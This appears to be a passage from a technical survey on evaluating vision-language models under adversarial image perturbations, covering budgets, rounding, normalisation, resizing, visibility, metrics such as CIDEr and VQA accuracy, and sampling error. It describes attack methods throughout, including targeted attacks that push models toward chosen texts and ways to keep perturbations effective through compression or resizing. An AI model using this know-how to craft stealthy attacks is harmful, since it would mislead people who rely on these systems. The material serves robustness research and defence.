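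The same $\varepsilon$ gives an attacker more freedom on a larger image. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked most of their classification datasets at 224 by 224 pixels, but attacked CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL-10 at their original, smaller sizes. On a 32 by 32 CIFAR10 image, the attacker controls 3,072 values, compared with 150,528 at 224 by 224. The reported averages over 13 datasets at 4/255 therefore combine attacks with very different amounts of freedom.

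### Saving, resizing and normalising

PGD treats colour values as continuous numbers, so it can move a value from 100 to 100.6. An 8-bit file stores only whole numbers, so 100.6 has to be rounded to 101. If the original image came from an 8-bit file and the budget is a whole number of 1/255 steps, rounding to the nearest step never takes a value outside the budget. But rounding can weaken the attack. It changes a value by up to half a step, which is half of the budget at 1/255 but only an eighth of it at 4/255.

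At a budget of 1/255, rounding to whole pixel levels erases a change of 0.4 levels and increases a change of 0.6 levels to a full level. Changes of exactly one level survive, and PGD's sign-based updates push many values to that limit. The loss from rounding therefore depends on how many changes end up between zero and one level. A search found no published measurements of this effect on VLMs at 1/255.

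Some software drops the fraction instead of rounding, which is worse. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 1/255, an increase to 101 may be held in memory as 100.99999. The file then stores 100, and the change is lost. A decrease to 99 may be held as 98.99999, which the file stores as 98, two steps below the original and outside the budget.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by saving each altered image in a lossless format and scoring the model on the reloaded file. The worst-case score on these images can't be lower than the worst case over all continuous values, because every 8-bit image within the budget is also a valid continuous one. A score on unsaved images is a fair measure of robustness to continuous perturbations, but it may exaggerate what an attacker could do with a file posted online.

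Lossy formats such as JPEG change many pixel values by more than rounding does. In *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), a paper on a defence that rewords the user's question, JPEG compression of images attacked at 2/255 raised LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 45% to 68%. An attacker who accounted for the compression when searching for a perturbation would probably lose less of the attack's effect.

Images are also often resized before they enter the encoder. A photograph may have 640 by 480 pixels, while the encoder takes 224 by 224 or 336 by 336, and the evaluator can apply the budget to either the original file or the resized image. If the software shrinks an image by averaging blocks of four pixels, raising one colour value by one step in all four raises the average by one step, but raising it in two and lowering it equally in the other two leaves the average unchanged. A perturbation built at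 one size can therefore lose much of its effect at another, unless the attacker includes the resizing in the gradient computation.

When an image is shrunk by averaging separate blocks of pixels, an attacker who changes the original can produce the same small images as one who changes the small image directly within the same budget, apart from rounding. This is not true of bicubic resizing, a common method, because it mixes overlapping neighbourhoods and gives some pixels negative weights. A change within the budget on the original can then slightly exceed it on the small image. A paper should therefore state whether the budget applies to the original or the resized image.

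The most serious of these mistakes concerns normalisation. Before an image enters CLIP's encoder, the software subtracts an average $\mu_c$ from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of about 0.27:

$$\tilde{x}_c = \frac{x_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation $\sigma_c$, so a change of $\delta$ in the real image becomes $\delta/\sigma_c$. If the attack code applies $\varepsilon$ to the normalised values, the real budget is only $\varepsilon\sigma_c$. Reported budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are then about 1.1/255 and 2.2/255 in real pixels. A reported 1/255 becomes about 0.27/255, so every change rounds to zero when the image is saved.

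The correct budget for normalised values is $\varepsilon/\sigma_c$ in each channel. It is simpler to make normalisation the first layer of the attacked model and apply the budget before it. Clipping limits must also match the scale of the values. Normalised values run from about −1.8 to 2.1, so clipping them to between 0 and 1 would badly distort the image and lower the score for reasons unrelated to the attack.

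Subtracting the original from the altered image and reporting the largest difference catches most of these errors. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) includes this check for an attack at 8/255. The largest change was exactly 8/255 for every combination of model and dataset, so the attack used its full budget without exceeding it.

### Where the budgets come from

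Mao and colleagues used a budget of 1/255 to train TeCoA in early work on CLIP's robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues describe 4/255 as standard for ImageNet. They also trained encoders at 2/255, because this kept clean performance close to CLIP's and still gave some robustness at 4/255.

Schlarmann and Hein tested OpenFlamingo at 1/255 and 4/255 in 2023. They wanted perturbations that an honest user would not notice, and contrasted their budgets with those of jailbreak attacks, which are commonly 16/255 or more. A budget of 8/255 is common in transfer attacks, which build an image on one model and use it against another. *Chain of Attack* (2024) found that larger budgets made these attacks stronger but lowered image quality, and suggested a compromise such as 8/255. *Robust-LLaVA* later included 8/255 in tests of robust encoders.

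The table shows Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted results without context images, from 500 steps of APGD on 1,000 samples per dataset. The scores are CIDEr for the two captioning datasets and accuracy for the other two.

| Dataset | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

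An attack with a budget of 1/255, one 8-bit step, cut the COCO score by 89% and OK-VQA accuracy by 94%. Quadrupling the budget could lower them only a little further, and at 4/255 the COCO score is below that of randomly shuffled human captions. These budgets are therefore nearly useless for comparing undefended models, which all score close to the minimum under a strong attack. Smaller budgets might separate the models, but an 8-bit file can't store a change of less than one step.

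Schlarmann and Hein also tested how much of the perturbation the attack needs. For each image, they kept the largest 60% of the changes and set the rest to zero. The COCO score was 24.99 at 1/255 and 3.65 at 4/255, so the reduced perturbation at 1/255 still removed 70% of the clean score. An attacker limited to 60% of the values from the start could probably lower the score further, since this search used all of them.

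This is the closest available evidence on rounding. Rounding at 1/255 also deletes the smallest changes, but it enlarges the others to a full step, which may restore some of the lost effect. The result suggests an untargeted attack would keep most of its strength in a saved file, though targeted attacks may lose more. With the target "Please reset your password", Schlarmann and Hein could keep 60% of the changes and still get a strong attack at 4/255, but they had to keep more at 1/255.

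### How visible the changes are

Papers often call these perturbations imperceptible, usually with little evidence. Schlarmann and Hein describe changes at 1/255 as hardly visible and support this with example images. Schlarmann and colleagues call 2/255 completely imperceptible and say that a user could notice 4/255 when paying close attention, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe attacks at 4/255 as imperceptible. Neither paper reports a test with human viewers.

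*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* measures how much an attack at 8/255 changes images, using LPIPS and SSIM. LPIPS compares two images through the features of a neural network and is 0 for identical images. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure and is 1 for identical images. Between clean and attacked images, the average LPIPS was 0.067 and the average SSIM was 0.892. For comparison, saving the clean image as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping it by two pixels and resizing it gave 0.074. The attack's changes were perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images, and the paper does not claim that they are invisible.

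The comparison with cropping is less reassuring than it looks, because two changes with the same LPIPS can differ in how suspicious they look. Someone who sees only the altered photograph cannot tell that two pixels have been cropped, but may well notice the grain that a perturbation adds to a clear blue sky.

Perturbations are also more visible in flat, uniform regions of an image than in textured ones, according to *VIP* (2025), which studies attacks that hide parts of an image from VLMs. Its attacks with no fixed budget had higher image-quality scores than those with a budget of 0.2, or 51/255. That budget is far larger than the ones discussed here, so the exact results don't carry over, but texture probably still affects visibility. For example, a change of 4/255 may be invisible on gravel but faintly visible on a white wall.

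A direct test would show people one image at a time, half of them altered, and ask whether each had been altered. With 400 judgements, guessing gives between 45% and 55% correct answers about 95% of the time, so a score above 55% would be evidence that people can see the changes. Without such a test, it is reasonable to assume that most users would miss changes of 1/255 or 2/255, but less reasonable to assume this for 4/255 or 8/255.

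This uncertainty matters for claims about stealthy attacks but much less for robust scores in general, which only require that the right answer stays the same.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Two models can look equally robust at one budget and very different at another. Schlarmann and colleagues trained two small ViT-B/32 CLIP encoders at 1/255, one with TeCoA and the other with FARE. The table shows their average accuracy on the 13 zero-shot classification datasets.

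| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 | 9.6 |
| FARE | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 | 2.9 |

At 1/255, the average accuracies of TeCoA and FARE differ by 0.2 points. With 1,000 images per dataset, the standard error of each average is up to 0.44 points, so this test can't show which encoder is more robust. Someone who tested only at 1/255 would prefer FARE for its higher clean accuracy. At 4/255, however, TeCoA's accuracy is more than three times FARE's.

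The original TeCoA encoder from Mao and colleagues, also trained at 1/255 but with fewer attack steps and more passes over the data, scored 38.2%, 27.1% and 9.8% at the same three budgets. Scores fell almost equally for the two TeCoA encoders despite their rather different training setups, but changing the training objective from TeCoA to FARE made the decline much steeper.

The order can also reverse. The next table gives the averages for complete VLMs over two captioning and two question-answering datasets, under the 2024 ensemble attack.

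| Model and encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA² | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE² | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TeCoA⁴ | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, FARE² | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |

On OpenFlamingo, FARE² has a higher average score than TeCoA² at 2/255 and a lower one at 4/255. This reversal occurs on each of the four datasets, so averaging CIDEr scores with accuracies doesn't explain it. On COCO, for example, FARE² leads 34.2 to 31.6 at 2/255 and trails 19.5 to 21.2 at 4/255. On LLaVA, FARE² and TeCoA⁴ are level at 2/255, and TeCoA⁴ is clearly better at 4/255.

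Some changes in ranking between budgets are too small to trust. On TextVQA at 4/255, *Robust-LLaVA* reports 15.90% accuracy with the ViT-H encoder and 14.54% with the larger ViT-G. At 8/255, ViT-G scores higher, with 10.18% against 8.24% for ViT-H. With 500 images, each score at 8/255 has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the change in order could be due to chance.

Targeted attacks can need a larger budget to reveal a difference between models. In the same paper, the targeted attacks failed against both FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ at the smaller budgets. At 8/255, they broke FARE⁴ and succeeded in 2 of 75 attempts against Sim-CLIP⁴.

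### Training budgets and testing budgets

FARE² and TeCoA⁴ differ in both training method and training budget, so comparing them on LLaVA can't show which difference matters. A cleaner comparison keeps the method and architecture the same. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/32 encoder with FARE at 4/255 while choosing their training settings.

| Training budget for FARE | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
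|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.5 | 20.1 | 2.9 |
| 4/255 | 48.6 | 33.7 | 21.9 |

Training at the larger budget lowered clean accuracy by 11.9 points and raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 by 19.0 points. Which encoder is better depends on the image perturbations expected in use. Testing only at 4/255 will favour encoders trained at 4/255, while testing mainly on clean images will favour those trained at smaller budgets.

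An encoder can keep some robustness above its training budget. FARE² still helps at 4/255, and ViT-G, trained at 4/255, still helps LLaVA at 8/255. Training at a given budget also doesn't guarantee safety within it, because adversarial training only lowers the loss on the harmful images its own attack finds. Anyone who calls an encoder "robust at 4/255" should therefore state whether 4/255 was the training budget, the test budget or both.

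### Score-against-budget curves

If researchers plot each model's score at several budgets, they don't have to choose one budget in advance. The curves show how quickly each model's score declines and where two models' curves cross. For VLMs, a useful set of budgets would be 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, plus one so large that no defence could work.

Testing at closely spaced budgets can also show which attacks grow stronger as the budget increases. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-VL at seven budgets from 0.002 to 0.005, in the paper's own units, and scores the outputs with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. Over this range, BERTScore precision fell from 0.896 to 0.847 under an attack called BSA, but only from 0.937 to 0.931 under another attack. The second attack gained almost nothing from the larger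 budget, so its results provide little evidence about the model's robustness.

A flat curve often indicates this problem. Xu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQAv2 at four budgets, with and without their defence.

| | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86% | 45% | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| With PDA | 87% | 75% | 74% | 74% | 72% |

They conclude that the defence remains effective under stronger attacks. But the undefended model's accuracy also hardly changes above 2/255, even though Schlarmann and colleagues had reduced the same model's accuracy to 2.9% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. The PGD attack was evidently far from the worst case, so the defended model's steady accuracy could as easily be due to a weak attack as to a good defence.

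*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) makes the attack's weakness easier to see because it tests budgets up to the maximum. Under PGD, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 87.4% on clean images to 80.4% at 2/255, 79.0% at 8/255 and 67.4% at 128/255. It was still 51.4% at 255/255, even though that budget lets the attacker replace the photograph with any image. The attack took only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

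Fox and colleagues also found a smaller drop for Llama 3.2 Vision than for LLaVA, and suggest that its architecture and training may make it more robust. But Llama's accuracy was 33.0% at 8/255 and 37.4% at 128/255, and worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The comparison therefore shows how well a short PGD run worked on each model, which may have little to do with their robustness.

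The success rate of a targeted attack can also be misleading when it stays flat as the budget grows. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), success against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B exceeded 45% at the larger budgets, while success against Phi-3.5-Vision stayed near 2% at every budget. The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust. That may be right, but a different attack by Wang and colleagues made Phi3, a model from the same family, produce chosen outputs in at least 78% of attempts. A flat success rate is therefore a reason to try another attack before concluding that the model is robust.

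Each budget on the curve needs a separate attack. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) found that scaling down perturbations from a neural network trained to generate them at 16/255, or clipping them, did not preserve their effect at 8/255. A network trained directly at 8/255 succeeded on 22.1% of images, about the same as an existing gradient-based attack at that budget. Shrinking the perturbations from one large-budget attack would therefore overstate a model's robustness at smaller budgets.

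Results do carry over in the other direction, because an image that is harmful at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. For tasks with right and wrong answers, let $\varepsilon_i^*$ be the smallest tested budget at which any attack broke image $i$, counting an error on the clean image as 0 and an image that no attack broke as infinity. The measured curve is then

$$\hat{R}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\,i : \varepsilon_i^* > \varepsilon\,\}\big|$$

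If the attack breaks an image at 2/255 but fails on it at 4/255, this formula counts the image as broken at both budgets. For captions, the evaluator can keep the lowest score found at the current budget or any smaller one. The resulting curve never rises as the budget grows, but it can still be far too high if every search was weak, so the raw scores for each budget should appear next to it.

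## Reading CIDEr and question-answering accuracy under attack

Researchers designed CIDEr and VQA accuracy to rank models on ordinary images by comparing each model's text with text that people wrote for the same image. When a model is under attack, its scores can be hard to interpret without knowing how each metric is computed and what counts as a bad score.

### How CIDEr is computed

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed the score to measure how close a caption comes to what most people would write. It compares words and phrases of up to four words and gives rare ones more weight. For a caption $c$ and human captions $s_1,\dots,s_m$, the formula in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) amounts to

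$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\cos\big(g^n(c),\, g^n(s_j)\big)$$

The vector $g^n(c)$ has one entry for each phrase of $n$ words. Each entry is the phrase's frequency in the caption $c$ multiplied by a rarity weight, $\log(N/N_k)$, where $N$ is the number of images and $N_k$ is the number of images whose human captions contain the phrase.

Suppose the only human caption is again "A dog on a beach", in a set of 1,000 images. The word "a" occurs in the captions of all 1,000 images, "on" in 500, "dog", "cat" and "running" in 50 each, and "beach" in 20. The weights are then 0 for "a", 0.69 for "on", 3.00 for the three words with 50 images and 3.91 for "beach". The caption "A cat on a beach" shares "on" and "beach" with the human caption, so its similarity for single words is

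$$\frac{0.69^2 + 3.91^2}{0.69^2 + 3.00^2 + 3.91^2} \approx 0.64$$

The table gives the full calculation for three captions, with the same weight for all longer phrases to keep it simple.

| Caption | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog running on a beach | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.45 |
| A cat on a beach | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.37 |
| A puppy by the sea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

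The caption with the wrong animal scores almost as well as the first one, while the accurate caption about a puppy scores zero. Using five human captions instead of one reduces this problem, since one of them may include "puppy" or "sea".

The standard CIDEr software multiplies the average similarity by 10, and papers usually multiply it by another 100. LLaVA's clean score of 115.5 on COCO therefore corresponds to an average similarity of only about 0.12. People describe the same photograph in very different words, so even good captions share few long phrases with the human ones. According to Schlarmann and Hein, the best model in 2023 scored 155.1.

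Shuffled human captions give a baseline for the low end of the scale. They averaged a CIDEr score of 3.01 over 100 random reassignments of 1,000 captions, with a standard deviation of 0.81. LLaVA with the undefended CLIP encoder scored 3.1 at 4/255, so by this measure its captions fitted the images no better than captions written for other photographs.

An attacked model can score even lower, because shuffled captions still use typical COCO phrases such as "a man" and "on a table". At 4/255, OpenFlamingo described a group of giraffes by repeating "spider web", which has almost nothing in common with any COCO caption. Differences between scores below about 3 are therefore a poor measure of how much of the image a model still recognises.

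The rarity weights also depend on which images the evaluator scores. The rarest phrase has a weight of $\log 500 \approx 6.2$ in a set of 500 images and 8.5 in a set of 5,000. Schlarmann and colleagues computed clean scores on all available images and attacked scores on 500 of them. If the software took the weights from the images being scored, part of the difference between clean and attacked CIDEr comes from the change in weights rather than the attack.

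### How VQA accuracy is computed

Ten people answered each question in the original VQA dataset, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. The standard score leaves out each person in turn and compares the model's answer $a$ with the other nine:

$$\mathrm{accuracy}(a) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\text{people other than } k \text{ who answered } a}{3}\Big)$$

Suppose the question is "What colour is the umbrella?" and five people answered "blue", three "navy" and two "purple".

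| Model's answer | People who gave it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 5 | 1 |
| navy | 3 | 0.9 |
| purple | 2 | 0.6 |
| dark blue | 0 | 0 |

An attack that changes the answer from "blue" to "navy" lowers the model's score by 0.1, while changing it to "dark blue" lowers the score by 1. The highest possible score for a question can also be below 1. For example, it is 0.3 if all ten people gave different answers.

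Some papers use a more lenient rule under the same name. Fox and colleagues counted an answer as fully correct if it matched any of the human answers, or if either text contained the other. "Purple" and "dark blue" would both score 1, and "no" would match "not sure". LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 87.4% on clean VQAv2 images under this rule, compared with 75.5% in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. The two papers used different samples, but the rule probably explains much of the gap.

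### Accuracy without the image

A model can often guess an answer from the question alone. In the original VQA dataset, "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions that began with "How many", according to *A survey on VQA_Datasets and Approaches* (2021). *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced VQAv2, which makes guessing less useful by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers. Every model tested did significantly worse on the new dataset.

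Pairing lowers the accuracy a model can get by guessing, but not to zero. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both images in a pair, so it can be fully right on at most about half the questions. It should get close to half on yes-or-no questions. If 40 of 100 questions are yes-or-no and the model guesses 20 of those correctly, plus 12 of the other 60, its blind baseline is 32%.

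An attack can push accuracy below this baseline by steering the model away from its right guesses. When the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", lowering the probability of "yes" mostly raises that of "no". Targeted attacks that push the model to answer "Maybe" or "Word" also remove lucky guesses. This is how LLaVA with plain CLIP fell to 0.0% on VQAv2 at 4/255.

A robust accuracy of 30% is therefore better than a blind score of 30%, since the model kept those answers while an attacker was trying to change them. But the model may not have used the image to answer. An evaluator can check this by taking the questions the model answered correctly under attack and asking them again with grey images. If the model still gets most of them right, the robust score reflects the language model's strong priors more than robust processing of the image.

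### Absolute drop and share retained

An attack's effect can be measured as points lost or as the share of the clean score that remains. The table shows both for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the FARE⁴ encoder, under the ensemble attack at 4/255.

| Dataset and score | Clean | 4/255 | Absolute drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, CIDEr | 102.4 | 40.9 | 61.5 | 39.9% |
| Flickr30k, CIDEr | 61.6 | 22.8 | 38.8 | 37.0% |
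| TextVQA, accuracy | 27.6 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 39.5% |
| VQAv2, accuracy | 68.3 | 30.5 | 37.8 | 44.7% |

The absolute drop is largest on COCO, followed by Flickr30k, VQAv2 and TextVQA. The share of the clean score retained is lowest on Flickr30k, followed by TextVQA, COCO and VQAv2. TextVQA has the smallest absolute drop only because its clean score is so low that it could lose at most 27.6 points. Comparing a drop in CIDEr with a drop in accuracy also makes little sense, because a CIDEr point and a percentage point are different units.

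The share retained has no units, so it is the better choice for comparing datasets. It is weaker for comparing models, because a low clean score raises the share. On TextVQA, TeCoA⁴ scores 20.7% on clean images and 9.3% under attack. Both scores are lower than FARE⁴'s, yet TeCoA⁴ retains 44.9% of its accuracy and FARE⁴ only 39.5%.

Dividing both models' attacked scores by the undefended model's clean score avoids this. LLaVA with plain CLIP scores 37.1% on clean TextVQA, so under attack FARE⁴ keeps 29.4% of that score and TeCoA⁴ keeps 25.1%. This measure also includes the accuracy that each defence loses on clean images.

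### Averaging CIDEr with percentages

Schlarmann and colleagues also report the plain average of the four scores, which for FARE⁴ is 65.0 on clean images and 26.3 at 4/255. Other papers average similar sets of tasks. The scores with the largest values affect the average most. COCO accounts for 40% of FARE⁴'s drop, and TextVQA for only 11%.

The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for CIDEr. The average at 2/255 is 33.2 for FARE² and 33.1 for TeCoA⁴. If the CIDEr scores are left as the software prints them, so that COCO is 0.536 instead of 53.6, the averages become 12.6 for FARE² and 13.6 for TeCoA⁴. The first pair of averages is nearly tied because FARE²'s small leads on three datasets roughly cancel its 6.1-point deficit on VQAv2.

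Reporting each dataset separately is safer. If a single number is necessary, one can divide each score by the undefended model's clean score on the same dataset and then average the results. For FARE⁴ at 4/255, this gives 35.4% on COCO, 29.4% on Flickr30k, 29.4% on TextVQA and 40.9% on VQAv2, averaging 33.8%. This average doesn't depend on the units of the scores, though weighting the datasets equally is still a choice.

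### Sampling error with 500 images

All the attacked scores in these comparisons come from 500 images per dataset, and a different 500 would give somewhat different scores. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.305 \times 0.695}{500}} \approx 0.040$$

FARE⁴'s 30.5% on VQAv2 is therefore uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. The true margin is slightly smaller because VQAv2 gives partial credit, while the formula treats every answer as right or wrong.

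At 4/255, TeCoA⁴ scores 31.7% on VQAv2, 1.2 points above FARE⁴. If each encoder had its own random sample, the margin of error on their difference would be about 5.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Researchers normally test both models on the same images. This makes the comparison more precise because hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and these shared effects cancel in the difference. The precision depends on $d$, the fraction of questions that only one model answers correctly. When the accuracy gap is small, its 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions.

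| Questions on which the models differ | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9 points |
| 10% | 2.8 points |
| 5% | 2.0 points |

A 1.2-point gap would exceed the margin only if the two encoders differed on fewer than about ten of the 500 questions. That is implausible, because their clean accuracies are already 5.1 points apart. VQAv2 therefore can't show which encoder is more robust at 4/255. Evaluators could calculate the exact margin if papers published per-image results along with the averages.

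The formula doesn't work for CIDEr, because a single image can score far above 100. If the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of 60 points, 500 images would give a margin of about 5.3 points. An evaluator can estimate the real margin by drawing 500 images at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, a few thousand times and measuring how much the average score varies between draws. These margins don't include the error from a weak attack, which can be much larger and always makes the model look more robust than it is.

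### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

On the 500 clean VQAv2 questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 87.4% and Llama 3.2 Vision only 42.8%. This gap is another problem, besides the weak attack, with the suggestion by Fox and colleagues in December 2025 that Llama may be more robust.

| Budget | LLaVA, drop in points | Llama, drop in points | LLaVA, share retained | Llama, share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
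| 2/255 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 92% | 85% |
| 8/255 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 90% | 77% |
| 16/255 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 88% | 85% |
| 128/255 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 77% | 87% |
| 255/255 | 36.0 | 10.2 | 59% | 75% |

(The last Llama row uses a clean accuracy of 41.6%, because Fox and colleagues had to repeat that run on a new sample.)

Llama's accuracy drops less than LLaVA's at four of the five perturbation budgets, but LLaVA retains a larger share of its original accuracy at all three budgets up to 16/255, the only ones in the table that could count as small. Llama leads clearly only at 128/255 and 255/255, where a model that relies on the image should lose nearly all its accuracy, so a small drop there isn't a sign of good vision. LLaVA is also more accurate at every budget.

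Llama's clean accuracy is low compared with the 75.2% that Meta reports for the same model on VQAv2. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own setup, such as the prompt format or image preparation. They argue that the gap matters little because they measure the change in accuracy. But a setup that lowers clean accuracy can also change the size of the drop, because a model can lose only the answers it gets right. For example, a model with 0% clean accuracy would have no drop.

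A faulty setup might also make the model rely less on the image. If the software passed on a badly processed image, Llama would answer more of the questions from their wording, and changes to the pixels would affect its answers less. The small drop in accuracy could then be mistaken for robustness. A fair comparison would first bring Llama close to its published accuracy, then attack both models on the questions that both answer correctly without an attack, using a stronger search than the short PGD runs in this study.

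### What word overlap misses

Vedantam and colleagues found that CIDEr matched human judgements better than earlier scores did on sentences from a variety of sources, but none of those sentences came from attacked models. Attacks on the sequence loss can produce harmless rewordings, such as "the dog running on the beach", which lower CIDEr as if the model had made a mistake.

Neither CIDEr nor VQA accuracy measures how harmful a mistake is. If a caption changes from "A car stops at a red light" to "A car stops at a green light", its CIDEr score remains fairly high because most of the words and several phrases still match, even though the changed word matters most for a driver-assistance system. VQA accuracy does penalize answering "green" instead of "red", but it gives the same score of zero for answering "maroon".

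Another part of the shortfall under attack is already present on clean images. LLaVA with FARE⁴ scores 68.3% on clean VQAv2 images, so about 32 of the roughly 70 points it lacks at 4/255 come from ordinary mistakes and disagreement among the human answers. An attack can even make an individual caption more accurate. In the tests of Schlarmann and colleagues, the undefended LLaVA described one photograph as a hospital bed with a blue sheet and a monitor. LLaVA with FARE⁴ described only a computer monitor on a table in the clean image, but a hospital room with a TV on the wall after the attack. The target text was a false claim about vaccination, which may have pushed the features towards medical scenes.

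### CLIPScore and language-model judges

CLIPScore compares CLIP embeddings, usually those of the caption and the image, so it does not depend on exact wording. If the evaluator scores the caption against the attacked image, the perturbation can distort the score as well as the model's output, so the evaluator should always use the clean image.

Xu and colleagues used CLIPScore to measure how similar LLaVA's captions were to human descriptions. "A puppy by the sea" would presumably score well. The drawback is the narrow range of scores. The undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.858 on clean images and 0.753 at 2/255, retaining 88% of its CLIPScore but 52% of its VQAv2 accuracy in the same study. The best defence for captions, the FARE encoder, scored only 0.806 under attack.

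A score of 0.753 is hard to interpret without a reference point, such as the score for shuffled COCO captions. If shuffled captions scored 0.70, the attack would have removed two thirds of the range between that baseline and the clean score, and if they scored 0.40, less than a quarter. An evaluator can measure this baseline in minutes. CLIP embeddings may also be too coarse to distinguish a caption about a red light from one about a green light, since the two share their subject and nearly all their words.

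A language model used as a judge can compare meanings more directly. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, each vision-language model wrote one sentence about the clean image and one about the attacked image, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether the two sentences described the same content. An untargeted attack counted as successful if they did not. At a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), success rates ranged from 93.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 99.8% for FastVLM.

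Here the judge compares the model's descriptions of the clean and attacked images, so an attack counts as failed if the description was already wrong and stays wrong in the same way. The judge is also given only the two descriptions, without the image. If one mentions a dog on a beach and the other waves at sunset, it may call them different even though both fit the photograph. Researchers can measure the rate of such false alarms by having the judge compare descriptions of the clean image with descriptions of a harmlessly altered copy, such as one cropped by a few pixels. If the judge called 20% of those pairs different, a 93% success rate would include many changes that did no damage.

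Judges have other weaknesses that CIDEr lacks. Their verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions and can change when the judge model is updated, so results from different papers are hard to compare. A judge may also favour text from related models, and here a Granite model judged several models, including Granite-Vision. But researchers can give a judge the human captions as a reference, along with a list of errors that matter for the application, such as wrong traffic lights or missing people. They should then check its verdicts on a few hundred captions against those of people who can see the clean images.

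## Whether encoder tests predict robustness in captioning and question answering

Training a LLaVA model around a new vision encoder and then attacking the whole model takes far more computation than attacking the encoder alone. Someone with a dozen candidate encoders would like a quick test that picks out the few worth building into a full model.

A quick encoder test could plausibly predict robustness in captioning and question answering, because LLaVA's language model receives the image only as encoder features. If an attacker can make a photograph of a dog produce the same features as a photograph of a cat, no language model can describe both photographs correctly. A robust model therefore needs a robust encoder. But a robust encoder may not be enough, because the connecting layer and the language model can still turn a small change in the features into a different word. A quick test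 also covers only part of the encoder's behaviour, since it usually uses one vector per image and a list of class names.

### The PGD-10 diagnostic

Many robust encoders come from image classification and have no matching text encoder, so they can't do zero-shot classification as CLIP does. *Robust-LLaVA* gets around this by fitting a linear map $A$ from the robust encoder's features $\phi_r(x)$ to CLIP's image features $\phi_c(x)$. For a batch of $B$ images, the map minimises

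$$L_{\mathrm{align}}(A) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|\phi_c(x_i) - A\,\phi_r(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

This training updates only $A$ and takes six passes over a subset of ImageNet. The mapped features $A\phi_r(x)$ lie in CLIP's space, so the tester can compare them with CLIP's text embeddings. PGD-10 then attacks the encoder and the map together at 1/255, with a loss that lowers the similarity between the image and its correct text. This gives a zero-shot robust accuracy for each dataset.

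Malik and colleagues used the same test in June 2026. Their main text gives a cosine version of the loss,

$$L_{\mathrm{align}}(A) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(1 - \cos(\phi_c(x_i),\, A\,\phi_r(x_i))\big)$$

although the algorithm in their appendix still has the squared distance. The choice probably matters little here, because zero-shot classification ignores the length of the image vector.

The map $A$ can make a robust encoder's features less robust. If an attack changes the robust features by $\Delta$, it changes the mapped features by $A\Delta$. Suppose the encoder learned to separate ImageNet's classes and represents other differences between images only faintly. To match CLIP, $A$ must magnify those faint differences, which also magnifies the attacker's changes. LLaVA's connecting layer may have to magnify faint differences in a similar way, which is a reason to expect the diagnostic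 to be informative.

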